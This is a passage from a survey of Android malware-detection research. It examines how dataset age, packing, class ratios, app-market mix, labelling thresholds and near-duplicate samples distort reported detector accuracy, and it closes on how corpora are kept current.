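The second detector's success with fixed features does not show that an old corpus stays useful, because that detector received new, correctly labelled apps every month. A list of permissions and function calls from 2015 could still describe malware in 2021, but newer apps were needed to learn how much weight to give each one. A small number of features may be responsible for the loss. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) attributes most of the decline in a Drebin-style detector to roughly 100 features.

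### Does repacking make old data worthless?

Repacking does not make old data worthless in general. In laboratory tests, learned Windows detectors still caught most known malware after researchers had packed it. But Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2024) found in *Navigating Concept Drift and Packing Complexity in Malware Family Classification* that packing can do serious damage in the field. Using samples from BODMAS, they trained a model on malware from August and September 2019 to identify a sample's family from its first 200 instructions, then tested it on 20 families over the next 12 months.

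Monthly accuracy ranged from 65.49% to 91.45%, but on unpacked samples alone it stayed above 85% in most months. The sample counts imply that packed samples made up only about 28% of the total but 67% of the errors. The model misnamed about 53% of packed samples and 10% of unpacked ones.

These figures do not show that repacking made the training data go stale. The model often associated a packer with a particular family. Among the misclassified samples packed with Petite, it assigned about 90% to the Wacatac family. It could have made this mistake as soon as it was trained. Packing alone also doesn't explain the results for other families. Only 7.9% of Padodor samples were packed, but the model classified just 9.9% of the family correctly. For Qqpass, 79% were packed and accuracy was 95.5%.

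Guldemir and colleagues also updated the model with 200 samples from February 2020, which raised its accuracy on March's malware from 71.5% to 91.7%. So either the packed files kept some usable information, or the failures in March had another cause. A model can also get a sample's family wrong and still correctly classify it as malware.

Field data rarely isolate repacking, because packed samples also differ from the rest in family and date. Laboratory tests do isolate it, but they don't show how often malware authors repack in ways that defeat a detector. A study able to separate the causes would need:

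- reliable dates for every sample, which Mishra and Stamp say few malware datasets have;
- a packed and an unpacked version of the same malicious code;
- family labels based on the code, so that an old family with a new name does not count as new;
- goodware from the same months and sources as the malware, with a record of which apps are packed;
- the Android version for which each app was built.

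Researchers could start with an old corpus and add four kinds of data: old malware in newer packers, unpacked new versions of known families, new families, and new goodware. If adding only the old malware in newer packers restored detection, repacking would be the main cause. Because the causes can reinforce one another, for instance when a new family uses a new packer, the researchers would have to test every combination of the four, using 2⁴ = 16 training sets of the same size. They would also need to compare apps built for the same Android version, so that changes in Android were not mistaken for changes in malware or goodware.

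## How does an unrefreshed dataset acquire class and spatial bias?

When nobody refreshes a malware corpus, its share of malware, the app stores it draws on and the antivirus verdicts behind its labels stay as they were when collection stopped, and go out of date along with its apps. A detector trained on the corpus can then learn to recognise an app's age or store instead of malicious behaviour, and a test on the same corpus will not reveal the mistake.

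Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. Temporal bias arises when the training and test sets have dates that could not occur together in real use, and spatial bias arises when the class ratio or mix of sources differs from that in real use.

### Three constraints on a fair test

To avoid both, Kan and colleagues set three constraints in *TESSERACT*:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
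2. Within each test period, the malware and the goodware must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its estimated share in real use.

Random cross-validation breaks the first constraint. The constraints on matching dates and realistic ratios concern how researchers assemble a dataset. A dataset that met them when it was built can break them as it ages, because later researchers add new goodware to the old malware or keep testing at a ratio that is no longer realistic.

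The constraint on the ratio of malware to goodware applies only to the test set, so researchers can choose the training ratio to suit their purpose. In a linear detector such as Drebin, more malware in the training data moves the boundary towards the goodware, so the detector catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. When 10% of the test apps were malware, Drebin's F1 score was 0.47 after training on 10% malware and 0.39 after training on 90%.

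### Old malware with new goodware

Many malware collections contain no goodware. MalGenome has none, and neither do at least five of the other Android datasets that Chow and colleagues list in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. Anyone training a detector on such a collection must find harmless apps elsewhere, and the easiest to get are those in app stores today.

At least three of the eight Android detectors that Allix and colleagues reviewed in 2014 used malware from collections such as MalGenome and goodware from app stores. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) found six published studies whose malware was older than their goodware. One of these studies combined malware from 2010–2016, including the Drebin and MalGenome samples, with goodware from 2019, and reported an accuracy of 98.7%.

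To measure how much the mismatch helped, Liu and colleagues collected 33,000 malicious and 132,000 harmless apps from 2010 to 2020. They trained Drebin on different combinations of years, with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless apps per year, and tested it by tenfold cross-validation.

| Malware from | Goodware from | Drebin's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
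| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Drebin got between 5% and 8% of the apps wrong when the malware and goodware dates matched, but less than 1% wrong when they didn't. Liu and colleagues then took the detector trained on old malware and new goodware and tested it on new malware and old goodware. Its accuracy was 14%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The detector with the opposite training data did even worse, at 9%.

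One feature that helps explain this is AdActivity, a component that displays Google's advertisements. It became part of Google's standard services for Android apps in 2013, so apps from 2010–2012 were very unlikely to contain it. When the goodware was new, Drebin treated AdActivity as strong evidence that an app was harmless, but when the malware was new, it treated the component as evidence of malware.

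When the malware was old and the harmless apps were new, a feature that Android had gained over the years was among the ten that mattered most for 90% of the harmless apps but only 18% of the malicious ones. When the two groups had matching dates across the whole decade, the figures were 49% and 33%.

Liu and colleagues make the same argument about features that Android has removed or discouraged, but their evidence here is weaker. At least one of these features was among the top ten features for 84% of the malware when old malware was paired with new goodware, and for 83% when the dates matched. Some of them may therefore be real signs of malware. One is a function that reads a phone's identifying number, which a spy might well want to use.

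The swapped test, which pairs new malware with old goodware, is also artificial, since both are new in real use. A detector that has learned to treat recent Android features as harmless would probably raise few false alarms but miss a lot of malware, because new malware uses those features too.

Taking malware and goodware from different years can lower a detector's score as well as raise it. When Kan and colleagues did this, Drebin's F1 score was 0.30, compared with 0.47 in their realistic test. Recognising an app's age helps a detector only if the test apps have the same date mismatch as the training apps, as they always do in tenfold cross-validation.

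### What the class ratio does to a score

Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. The table shows the detector's results for every 1,000 malicious apps as the number of harmless ones grows.

| Goodware to malware | Harmless apps | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 9 to 1 | 9,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 0.71 |
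| 99 to 1 | 99,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 0.24 |

The detector is the same in every row. In general, if r is its recall, f the share of harmless apps it flags (the false-positive rate) and p the share of malware among all the apps, then:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When a test set has equal numbers of benign and malicious samples, nearly all of the detector's alarms are correct. At 99 benign samples to 1 malicious, about six in seven alarms are false. To reach 64% precision at that ratio, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

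Tests on real apps show the same effect, though its size depends on the detector. Kan and colleagues removed goodware from their test set to raise the share of malware from 10% to 90%. The F1 score of a Drebin detector trained mostly on malware rose from 0.39 to 0.80. The score of a Drebin detector trained on 10% malware rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, because it missed so much malware that even near-perfect precision could not raise its F1 much.

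An unrealistic ratio can also hide ageing. On apps from its training years, 2012 to 2015, Drebin caught 95.3% of the malware and flagged 4.3% of the goodware in the tests by Molina-Coronado and colleagues, so the rates in the worked example are, if anything, a little pessimistic for a fresh detector. On apps from 2016 to 2019 the figures were 78.7% and 17.1%. Putting these rates into the formula gives Drebin's precision at each ratio:

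| Goodware to malware | Apps from the training years | Apps from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 96% | 82% |
| 9 to 1 | 71% | 34% |
| 99 to 1 | 18% | 4% |

With equal numbers of benign and malicious samples, the older detector looks somewhat worse than it used to, but with nine benign samples for every malicious one, two thirds of its alarms are false.

A store's real malware ratio can also change quickly, because stores remove malicious apps. When Wang and colleagues collected apps in August 2017, at least ten antivirus engines flagged 2.09% of those in Google's store. About eight months later, Google had removed over 84% of the flagged apps. If nothing else in the store had changed, the share would have dropped to about 0.3%. Tencent's store, one of the largest in China, had removed less than 9% of its flagged apps. A corpus made in August 2017 still contains the apps that were later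 removed, so its ratio reflects what the stores offered that month.

### How much Android software is malicious?

Many researchers now use nine harmless apps for every malicious one, or 10% malware, following the first version of *TESSERACT* in 2019. Kan and colleagues explain that 10% is a rough average of several estimates: about 6% from one security company's data, about 8% from an academic study of app stores, and between 6% and 10% from Google's security report for 2017. AndroZoo's records gave 16.3% in 2023. Kan and colleagues warn against treating 10% as a universal benchmark and recommend reassessing it regularly.

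These estimates do not all measure the same thing. AndroZoo's 16.3% probably includes every app that at least one engine flagged. About 9% of AndroZoo's apps have only one to three flags, and without them the share would be about 7%. The store matters at least as much as the number of engines, as Wang and colleagues' figures show:

| Store | Flagged by at least 1 engine | At least 10 engines | At least 20 engines |
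|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 17.03% | 2.09% | 0.32% |
| Huawei | 57.48% | 4.71% | 0.57% |
| Anzhi | 55.32% | 11.37% | 2.41% |
| PC Online | 55.93% | 24.01% | 8.37% |

Even the ranking of stores by their share of flagged apps depends on how many flags an app must have to be counted. Of the 17 stores in the study, Huawei's had the largest share of apps with at least one flag, but the second smallest share with at least ten.

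Some estimates put malware at 1% or less of the apps in Google's store. *Datasets of Android Applications*, a 2018 literature review, gives about 1% for the Google Play apps in AndroZoo, counting an app as malware if at least ten antivirus engines flagged it. Chow and colleagues required only two engines to agree and found 0.78% malware in a uniform sample of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. A lower threshold should produce a higher share, so Google's store probably became cleaner after 2017.

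Drebin's average score on that uniform sample was 0.09, compared with 0.43 on a sample with 10% malware and 0.59 on one with 42%. The low ratio of malware is one reason. Another is that the uniform sample contained about 206 malicious apps over three years, which is very few for training a detector.

Chow and colleagues still recommend 10% for now, because they lack a better source and a common figure makes datasets comparable. They observe that malware's share of AndroZoo's apps does not hold steady at 10% from month to month, and that finding the true share would require help from industry. The 10% figure is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it gives a poor idea of how many false alarms a detector would raise in Google's store. In the worked example, going from 10% malware to 1% cuts precision from 64% to 14%, a bigger change than most differences between competing detectors.

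There may be no single true share of malware, because the proportion differs between a store that screens new submissions, a phone that installs apps only from Google and a company that investigates suspicious files. Papers can partly avoid this problem by reporting recall and the false-positive rate, so that readers can calculate precision at whatever ratio they expect.

Some researchers still overlook the ratio of malware to benign apps. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), a study of privacy-preserving Android malware detection, orders its apps by date for realism. Yet 43% of its training apps are malware, and the share is similar in its validation and test sets.

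### Two datasets that obey the constraints and disagree

Chow and colleagues investigated why all five of their detectors scored higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent over the same years. Both are respected datasets that were designed to satisfy the three constraints. The detectors were Drebin, MalScan and the neural networks DeepDrebin, RAMDA and HCC. They differ enough in their features and algorithms that a peculiarity of one method could not explain the gap.

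To compare the datasets without relying on any detector, the researchers measured family overlap. This is the share of test malware that belongs to families already present in the training data:

family overlap = test malware from families seen in training / all test malware

If 350 of the 500 malicious apps in a month's test set belong to families seen in the training year, the overlap is 70%. This overlap declined steadily in Transcendent as new families replaced old ones, but showed no clear trend in APIGraph. So the two datasets contained different malware, even though they covered the same years.

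Chow and colleagues then tested five possible reasons: the kind of date stamp, the choice of training and test years, the app markets, the detection threshold and the size of the dataset. The markets had the largest effect.

### App markets

The table shows where the apps in each collection came from. An app can appear in more than one market, so a column can add up to more than 100%. VirusShare is a malware repository, not an app store.

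| Source | AndroZoo goodware | AndroZoo malware | Transcendent goodware | Transcendent malware | APIGraph goodware | APIGraph malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 94.9% | 29.5% | 95.3% | 49.3% | 99.99% | 10.1% |
| Anzhi | 1.6% | 29.3% | 3.2% | 37.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| AppChina | 2.6% | 22.7% | 2.3% | 11.3% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| VirusShare | 0.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 81.9% |

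In APIGraph, nearly all the goodware came from Google's store and most of the malware from VirusShare. A detector can do well on this dataset by learning to tell the two sources apart. In line with this, the detectors' false alarm rates were steady on APIGraph but varied much more on Transcendent.

Transcendent has a milder version of the same problem. It contains 26,387 malicious and 232,843 harmless apps, so its overall ratio is very close to the intended 10%. But the percentages in the table imply the following numbers for Anzhi, a Chinese store:

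malware: 26,387 × 37.57% ≈ 9,914

goodware: 232,843 × 3.24% ≈ 7,544

About 57% of the apps from Anzhi are therefore malware, compared with 5.5% of those from Google Play. A detector that learned only to recognise apps from Anzhi would have a useful clue to which apps are malware, without using any information about what the apps do.

That clue is now out of date because Anzhi, the store that supplied over a quarter of AndroZoo's malware, has closed. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024) report the closure in *AndroZoo* and give it as one likely reason why the repository gained fewer apps in 2023. An unrefreshed dataset keeps the same share of Anzhi apps even though the store no longer supplies new ones.

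Even while Anzhi was open, the mix of stores depended partly on when the apps happened to be collected. Only 1% of the apps in Allix and colleagues' 2014 study came from Anzhi, while 35% came from AppChina. Estimates of how much of Anzhi's catalogue was malicious also vary. At the same threshold of ten engines, the 2018 literature review gives 33% for the Anzhi apps in AndroZoo, three times the share Wang and colleagues found when they visited the store themselves.

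Markets also differ in the kind of malware they carry. Kuguo was the most common family in the Chinese stores that Wang and colleagues examined, accounting for 12.7% of the malware there but only 0.6% in Google's store. A detector trained on one market may have had few examples of the families that are common in another.

To measure the effect on detectors, Chow and colleagues took 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other markets combined. They used these to make training sets of 20,000 apps, half of them malware, and test sets of 5,000, a tenth of them malware. They repeated the sampling three times and averaged the F1 scores.

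| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | Range for all five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.524–0.841 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.514–0.782 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.227–0.298 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.262–0.416 |
| Half from each | Google Play | 0.740 | 0.576–0.799 |
| Half from each | Other markets | 0.659 | 0.467–0.781 |
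| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | The same | 0.899 | 0.814–0.936 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | The reverse | 0.082 | 0.061–0.082 |

Flagging every app in these test sets would give a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.18. Drebin scored only a little higher when it moved from Google Play to the other markets.

The last two rows show results when malware and goodware come from different markets. Drebin's score rose to 0.899, its best in the experiment. But the same detector had mostly learned which market an app came from, so it scored 0.082, much worse than flagging everything, when the markets were swapped in the test set so that the malware came from Google Play and the goodware from elsewhere.

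The experiment does not completely separate the effect of market from the effect of date. Chow and colleagues had too few apps to order them by time, and an app from a third-party store may be older or newer than one from Google's. Part of the gap between markets could therefore come from differences in the apps' ages, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This hardly matters for anyone using an old dataset, because the dataset may well have both problems and the detector can exploit either.

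### Detection thresholds as a filter

Researchers use a detection threshold to label apps as malware, but the threshold also determines which apps enter the dataset. They usually discard greyware, meaning apps that some engines flag but too few to meet the threshold. According to Chow and colleagues, a threshold of four engines excludes over 56% of all the apps in AndroZoo that any engine has flagged. APIGraph's threshold of 15 excludes even more.

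The apps that remain are probably easier to detect, since many antivirus products already recognise them. Chow and colleagues tested this by drawing new samples that imitated each dataset but used thresholds of 2, 4 and 15. HCC, generally the best of the five detectors, had an AUT of 0.84 on the original APIGraph, 0.83 on the imitation with a threshold of 4 and 0.77 on the one with a threshold of 2. The differences were larger in the last 18 months of the test period, when the scores were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. A high threshold can therefore make a detector appear to age more slowly than it does.

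On Transcendent, changing the threshold did not change HCC's average yearly AUT by a statistically significant amount. It was 0.46 on the original dataset, 0.45 with a threshold of two and 0.50 with a threshold of 15. So the threshold's effect depends on the rest of the collection.

The filter also tends to exclude newer malware. Antivirus companies need time to add signatures, so a month-old malicious app may have only three flags when a similar app from two years earlier has 20. With a high threshold, the filter keeps the older app as malware but discards the newer one as greyware. The most recent months of the dataset are then short of unfamiliar malware, which is the kind needed to test whether a detector is out of date. Researchers can reduce this problem by waiting, since earlier work that Chow and colleagues cite found that labels tend to settle within about a year. They must then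 scan the apps again, because a corpus that keeps its original labels also keeps the antivirus companies' early mistakes.

### The choice of years, and an audit of 42 datasets

A dataset that never changes tends to acquire a standard split into training and test years, and every paper's results then reflect the same chance effects of that split. On Transcendent, whether Drebin or MalScan scored higher depended on the training year. The reversal was starker on APIGraph, where RAMDA always beat MalScan, by as much as 0.81 to 0.65, when Chow and colleagues trained on 2014, 2015 or 2016 and tested on the following year. When they trained on 2017, MalScan won by 0.87 to 0.59.

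Chow and colleagues also checked how common these problems were. They started with papers from four leading security conferences that cited MalGenome or Drebin, added the top 100 Google Scholar results for "Android malware detection", and followed the citations of each new dataset they found. They reviewed 527 papers and identified 42 datasets, which 154 of the papers had used.

They judged each dataset on the five factors:

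- The makers of 33 datasets had ignored the kind of date stamp when sampling.
- Only seven had tested detectors on more than one division into years.
- Over half had mixed apps from several sources.
- Seven used a threshold of two engines, which is what Chow and colleagues recommend. Twenty used a higher threshold or mixed several labelling methods.
- Seventeen were large enough to be statistically representative, but nobody had explained their choice of size.

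Overall, 40 of the 42 datasets broke three or more of the recommendations. The other two were the original *TESSERACT* dataset and Transcendent.

This count is limited evidence against the datasets, because Chow and colleagues published their recommendations in 2025, after all of them had appeared, and some of the rules are open to dispute. One rule, for instance, counts a threshold of four as a violation. The two datasets that did best came from teams that included two of the audit's authors, so it isn't surprising that they share some of its assumptions. In one of them, Transcendent, more than half of the Anzhi apps are malware. The audit is good evidence that most researchers paid little attention to these choices, but it does not show how far wrong the published scores are.

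### Objections to the advice

The most disputed recommendation is to label an app as malware when at least two antivirus engines flag it. Chow and colleagues argue that a low threshold keeps more of the malware, and that two is the lowest value at which labels are reasonably stable. But two engines can easily be wrong about the same app. Wang and colleagues preferred ten because some engines are unreliable, and antivirus products often flag ordinary apps for containing an intrusive advertising library. Kan and colleagues left out greyware for a different reason. Including it could put a detector at a disadvantage if its developers had designed its features around another threshold.

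HCC may have done worse at a threshold of two because the additional malware was harder to detect, or because some of the additional apps were not malware. Somebody would have to examine a sample of those apps by hand to find out which. A high threshold does not guarantee correct labels either, since more than ten engines flagged most of the harmless Windows programs that Aghakhani and colleagues had packed.

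Chow and colleagues advise taking malware and goodware from the same market, and testing on each market separately if a dataset covers several, because this makes the results easier to interpret. Their own dataset, Hypercube, contains only apps from Google Play. That suits a detector for Google's store, but hundreds of millions of people in China get their apps elsewhere, and a detector trained on Google Play alone did very badly on the other markets. Mixed training sets did much better. Drebin scored 0.740 on Google Play after training on apps from both sources, only slightly below the 0.776 it reached after training on Google Play alone, and the mixed training did not lower its score on the other markets. A mixed corpus is the better choice for a detector that has to protect users of several stores, as long as each store supplies both malware and goodware.

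Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling in proportion to what exists favours large malware families and may leave out rare ones, including new families when they first appear. They add that their lower scores on Hypercube do not prove that it is more representative. Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use Hypercube. *More Is Never Less* (2026) uses an extended version with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, and calls it the least biased public dataset for Android malware detection that its authors know of.

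Chow and colleagues also leave packing and obfuscation to future work. None of their five factors requires malware and goodware to be packed equally often, so someone could follow all of their advice and still build a corpus that trains a detector to flag packed apps as malicious.

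## Does a larger corpus help if many samples are the same malware repacked?

A larger corpus helps a detector only if the extra samples contain something new, and repacked copies of the same malware rarely do. In several experiments, detectors trained without the copies did about as well as those trained with them, or better. Copies in the test set also distort the results, because a detector's score can depend on a few programs repeated many times.

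### Why files multiply faster than malware

Malware authors can use automated tools to re-sign, repack or slightly edit one malicious app thousands of times. Every copy has a new fingerprint, so a collection that identifies samples by fingerprint counts each copy as a new sample. Samples whose files differ but whose features are almost identical are called near-duplicates. For example, *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Drebin dataset contains 128 apps named com.soft.android.appinstaller that have different fingerprints but exactly the same program code.

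Repackaged malware samples are not always near-duplicates. The altered puzzle game and torch app from the earlier example contain the same rider but share only 3% of their features. Two re-signed copies of the altered puzzle game, however, would be near-duplicates.

Collections that draw on malware feeds get more samples from the families that change their files most often. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of VirusTotal's feed, covering 235 million files, with records from tens of millions of Windows devices. The ten largest Windows families in the feed were mostly worms and viruses, and none was among the ten that affected the most devices. The largest, Berbew, had 19.4 million files in the feed but was found on fewer than 2,000 devices. DotSetupIo, a potentially unwanted program, reached 1.1 million devices with only 198 files.

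The contrast is probably exaggerated. The researchers matched files by exact fingerprint, so if a family produces a new file at each infection, many of its infections won't match anything in the feed. They also stress that the feed is diverse, with 4,900 families of at least 100 samples each. Android files seem to change less often than Windows files, since a smaller share of them was new to VirusTotal.

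### How near-duplicates raise a score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious samples. Of these, 600 are near-duplicates of training samples, and the detector catches 99% of them, or 594. The other 400 are new, and it catches half, or 200.

reported recall: (594 + 200) / 1,000 ≈ 79%

recall on new malware: 200 / 400 = 50%

In general, if d is the share of near-duplicates in the test set, the reported recall exceeds the recall on new malware by:

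d × (recall on near-duplicates − recall on new malware)

Here that is 0.6 × (0.99 − 0.50) ≈ 0.29, or 29 percentage points. If the detector caught 95% of the new samples, the same 600 near-duplicates would add only 2.4 points. The harm therefore depends on both the number of copies and how much harder the new samples are to detect.

### How much duplicates change measured accuracy

Zhao and colleagues looked for duplicates in several Android collections, including AMD, which Wei and colleagues built, and RmvDroid, which contains malware from Google Play. The table shows how many samples remain if researchers keep one from each group of duplicates. The definition of a duplicate gets looser across the last three columns.

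| Collection | All samples | Same code file | Same sequence of instructions | Same calls to Android functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 5,560 | 3,559 | 2,859 | 2,646 |
| AMD | 24,553 | 19,205 | 12,863 | 11,735 |
| RmvDroid | 9,133 | 8,893 | 6,122 | 5,453 |

The definition of a duplicate matters most for families whose authors make small edits. In AMD's Mecor family, only 0.27% of samples had the same code file as another sample, but 97.58% had the same sequence of instructions.

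*R+R* (Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of the original Drebin dataset with a similar result. That analysis compared the malware samples by their instructions and found that only 50.65% were unique. Removing the duplicates changed which learning algorithms performed best.

Studies disagree about how much duplicates affect a detector's score. Zhao and colleagues trained a Drebin-style detector on sets of equal size, with and without duplicates, and tested it by tenfold cross-validation. Duplicates raised its scores by less than 1.32 percentage points. On the Drebin data, the F1 score for malware was 96.8% with code-file duplicates and 95.7% without them. Duplicates had a larger effect on clustering, where an algorithm sorts malware into families without using labels.

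Alam and colleagues found much larger effects in a time-ordered test. They represented apps from 2019 to 2021 with Drebin's features and treated samples with identical features as duplicates. In July 2020, the first test month, only 6.3% of the malware remained after they removed duplicates, including duplicates of earlier samples. Over the whole test period, removing duplicates lowered one neural network's F1 score from 74.7% to 57.4%. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, dropped only from 63.7% to 59.5%, which put it ahead of the neural network. On a second dataset, covering 2012 to 2018, removing duplicates lowered no model's F1 score by more than about seven points.

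The formula suggests why the results differ. In Zhao and colleagues' random splits, even the unique test apps came from the same period as the training apps, and the detector caught nearly all of them. In the time-ordered test, new malware was much harder to detect than repeated malware. Some of the drop may have other causes, because Alam and colleagues also removed duplicates from the training data and retuned each model.

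Duplicates can make monthly scores almost meaningless. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious samples had identical features, so a detector that missed one would miss them all, or 90.4% of the month's malware. Alam and colleagues trained the same neural network five times, changing only its random starting values. Two versions had F1 scores of about 94% that month, and the other three scored between 21% and 25%.

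A drop in score caused by duplicate samples is easy to mistake for ageing. In the older dataset, every model did worse in November 2015, when 190 of 488 malicious samples were identical, so a model that missed one missed all 190.

### Do extra copies improve training?

Molina-Coronado and colleagues removed apps that called the same Android functions equally often. This cut their malware from 4,800 samples to 2,588 but their harmless apps only from 4,800 to 4,291. They then retrained their eight detectors, again with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, and tested them on the original test set. Six of the eight improved overall, despite having fewer training apps. BasicBlocks gained the most, with recall rising from 82.3% to 89.3% and false alarms falling from 9.7% to 4.4%. Drebin's recall fell slightly, from 95.3% to 93.3%, though it raised fewer false alarms.

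The researchers think this happens because a learning algorithm can improve its training score most by classifying large groups of copies correctly, so it neglects rarer malware. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they kept the training set the same size and tested only on unique apps, replacing some varied samples with duplicates lowered a decision tree's accuracy by up to 2.45 points but made almost no difference to a support vector machine's.

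Larson and Leach (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*. They enlarged a training set with more copies of its own samples, and the resulting classifiers were no more accurate. Their classifiers turn a program's bytes into an image, and the study mostly covers naming malware families or types rather than detecting malware, so the result may not apply to every detector. But all three studies suggest that the number of distinct samples is a better guide to a corpus's value than the number of files.

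Removing duplicates also changes the class ratio. Molina-Coronado and colleagues started with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but only 38% of the apps left after removal were malware. Researchers therefore need to set the ratio after they remove duplicates.

### Three ways to find duplicates

| Samples compared by | What the method misses | What it may remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|
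| File fingerprint | Any copy that someone has re-signed or edited | Almost nothing |
| Feature vector | Copies that differ in even one feature, such as a server address | Different programs that look the same to the detector |
| Package name | Copies with new names | Repackaged malware that kept the original app's name |

Comparing file hashes is the most common way to remove duplicates, and the weakest. MalNet-Tiny, a dataset of images of Android code, already excluded files with identical hashes, but Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of its test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. When they removed duplicates by comparing the images, accuracy fell by 8.44 points. Five of seven datasets showed drops of between 3.7 and 10.5 points, and the other two showed no significant drop.

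Comparing feature vectors finds the copies that a detector can't tell apart, but the result depends on the features. Larson and Leach found near-duplicates for only 2.2% of the samples in one Windows collection when they compared static features, but for 19.7% when they compared pictures of the same files. To compare two detectors fairly, researchers therefore have to remove duplicates using one common set of features, as Alam and colleagues recommend.

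Different programs can have identical features, because packing can hide the differences between them. In MaleX, another Windows collection, 17,317 images belonged to groups of identical images that came from both malware and harmless programs. Keeping only one image from such a group would mean choosing one label and discarding the other.

Package names cause the opposite problem. Zhao and colleagues found three Drebin apps with the same instructions but different names, ending in "girlonfire", "fieldrunners" and "sonic", so comparing names would keep all three. Comparing names could also discard malware that belongs in the corpus, because a fake app may use a genuine app's package name to benefit from its reputation, as Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) explain in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*. Tegegn and Rubin accepted this risk when they kept one app per name.

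Kotzias and colleagues identify an app by its package name and signer together, which distinguishes a malicious copy from the original. Researchers who removed duplicates this way would keep the malicious copy, but they would also keep every further copy that its author signed with a new key.

Looser matching removes more copies but also more distinct apps. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) represents each app as a graph of which functions call which others, and treats apps as duplicates if six properties of their graphs match exactly. About 50,000 apps reached this last filtering step, and the finished dataset has 10,057. The researchers rejected approximate matching because it might discard distinct apps. They acknowledge that copies whose graphs differ by one or a few functions can therefore remain.

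### The case for keeping duplicates

The main argument for keeping duplicates is that users encounter them. If criminals send out 600 versions of one banking trojan, a detector that catches all of them protects more people than one that catches a single rare sample. In the worked example, 79% would be the right figure for a company if near-duplicates made up 60% of the samples its customers encountered. Zhao and colleagues accept keeping duplicates if researchers give a convincing reason.

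One reason to keep some duplicates is that a model retrained every month can stop detecting malware it used to detect. When Alam and colleagues tested monthly retraining, they therefore removed duplicates within each month but let the same sample reappear in later months.

The argument is weaker for collections that come from feeds, because the number of files is a poor measure of how many people encounter a family. Berbew and DotSetupIo are extreme examples on Windows. On Android, Kotzias and colleagues found that, of 12 million devices, about as many had encountered malware as potentially unwanted apps such as adware, even though there were many more distinct files of unwanted apps. To estimate how well a detector protects users, researchers would have to weight each sample by the number of devices it reached. Most lack that data, but they can at least report recall separately for near-duplicates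 and for new malware.

### From 102 pairs of apps to 4,076

A method tested on a small collection can also look good because the collection lacks the families that defeat it. *Scaling Up*, a 2025 replication study by da Costa, Medeiros and colleagues, retested a method for detecting repackaged malware that earlier researchers had evaluated on 102 pairs of original and repackaged apps. An automated tool runs each app in a sandbox and records its calls to sensitive Android functions. If the repackaged app makes a call that the original did not, the method labels it malware. The method involves no training, so duplicates can affect only the test.

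| | 102 pairs | 4,076 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The researchers counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. Using one, five or ten engines instead made almost no difference.

Most of the malware that the method missed came from one family, gappusin. The small collection had one gappusin sample and the large one had 1,337, or 46% of its malware, of which the method missed 1,170. It also missed 92 of the 207 samples of revmob, a family absent from the small collection. Da Costa and colleagues took apart 30 gappusin samples and found that the altered apps could download a different file from the one the original used, but made no new sensitive calls. The revmob samples they examined ran native code, which the method does not monitor.

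The researchers report that recall rises to 0.72 without the two families. That figure seems to exclude the samples from those families that the method missed but still count the 282 it caught. Of the 1,351 samples from other families, the method caught 893, a recall of 0.66. The two families account for about half of the drop from 0.90 to 0.40.

The larger collection was more informative because it covered 116 malware families instead of 17, but it probably also contains many near-duplicates. Of the 30 revmob samples that da Costa and colleagues examined, 22 fell into two groups, and the samples within each group had identical counts of unchanged, altered, new and deleted methods. In 29 of the 30 gappusin samples, the malware's author had altered the same method. The recall of 0.40 therefore depends partly on how many gappusin samples the collection happened to include.

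## How can a malware corpus be kept current?

Researchers keep a corpus current by repeating the work that built it. They collect new samples, date and label them, remove duplicates, select a subset, release it, and check the labels again later. Software can do most of this. The main obstacle is a shortage of recent labelled malware, because antivirus verdicts take time to settle and the largest public archive of Android apps has very little labelled malware from 2024 or later.

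### Collecting the samples

Much of the raw material comes from two repositories that are still growing. One is AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg project that has downloaded apps from Google's store and other markets since 2013. It had 27,429,858 app files in June 2026, many of them versions of the same app. At the end of 2023, Alecci and colleagues counted 8.7 million distinct apps among 23.9 million files.

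AndroZoo updates a list of all its files every night. According to its *Lists of APKs*, each entry gives the file's fingerprint, its package name, the markets where AndroZoo found it, the number of antivirus engines that flagged it and the date of that scan. Researchers can therefore choose apps before downloading any.

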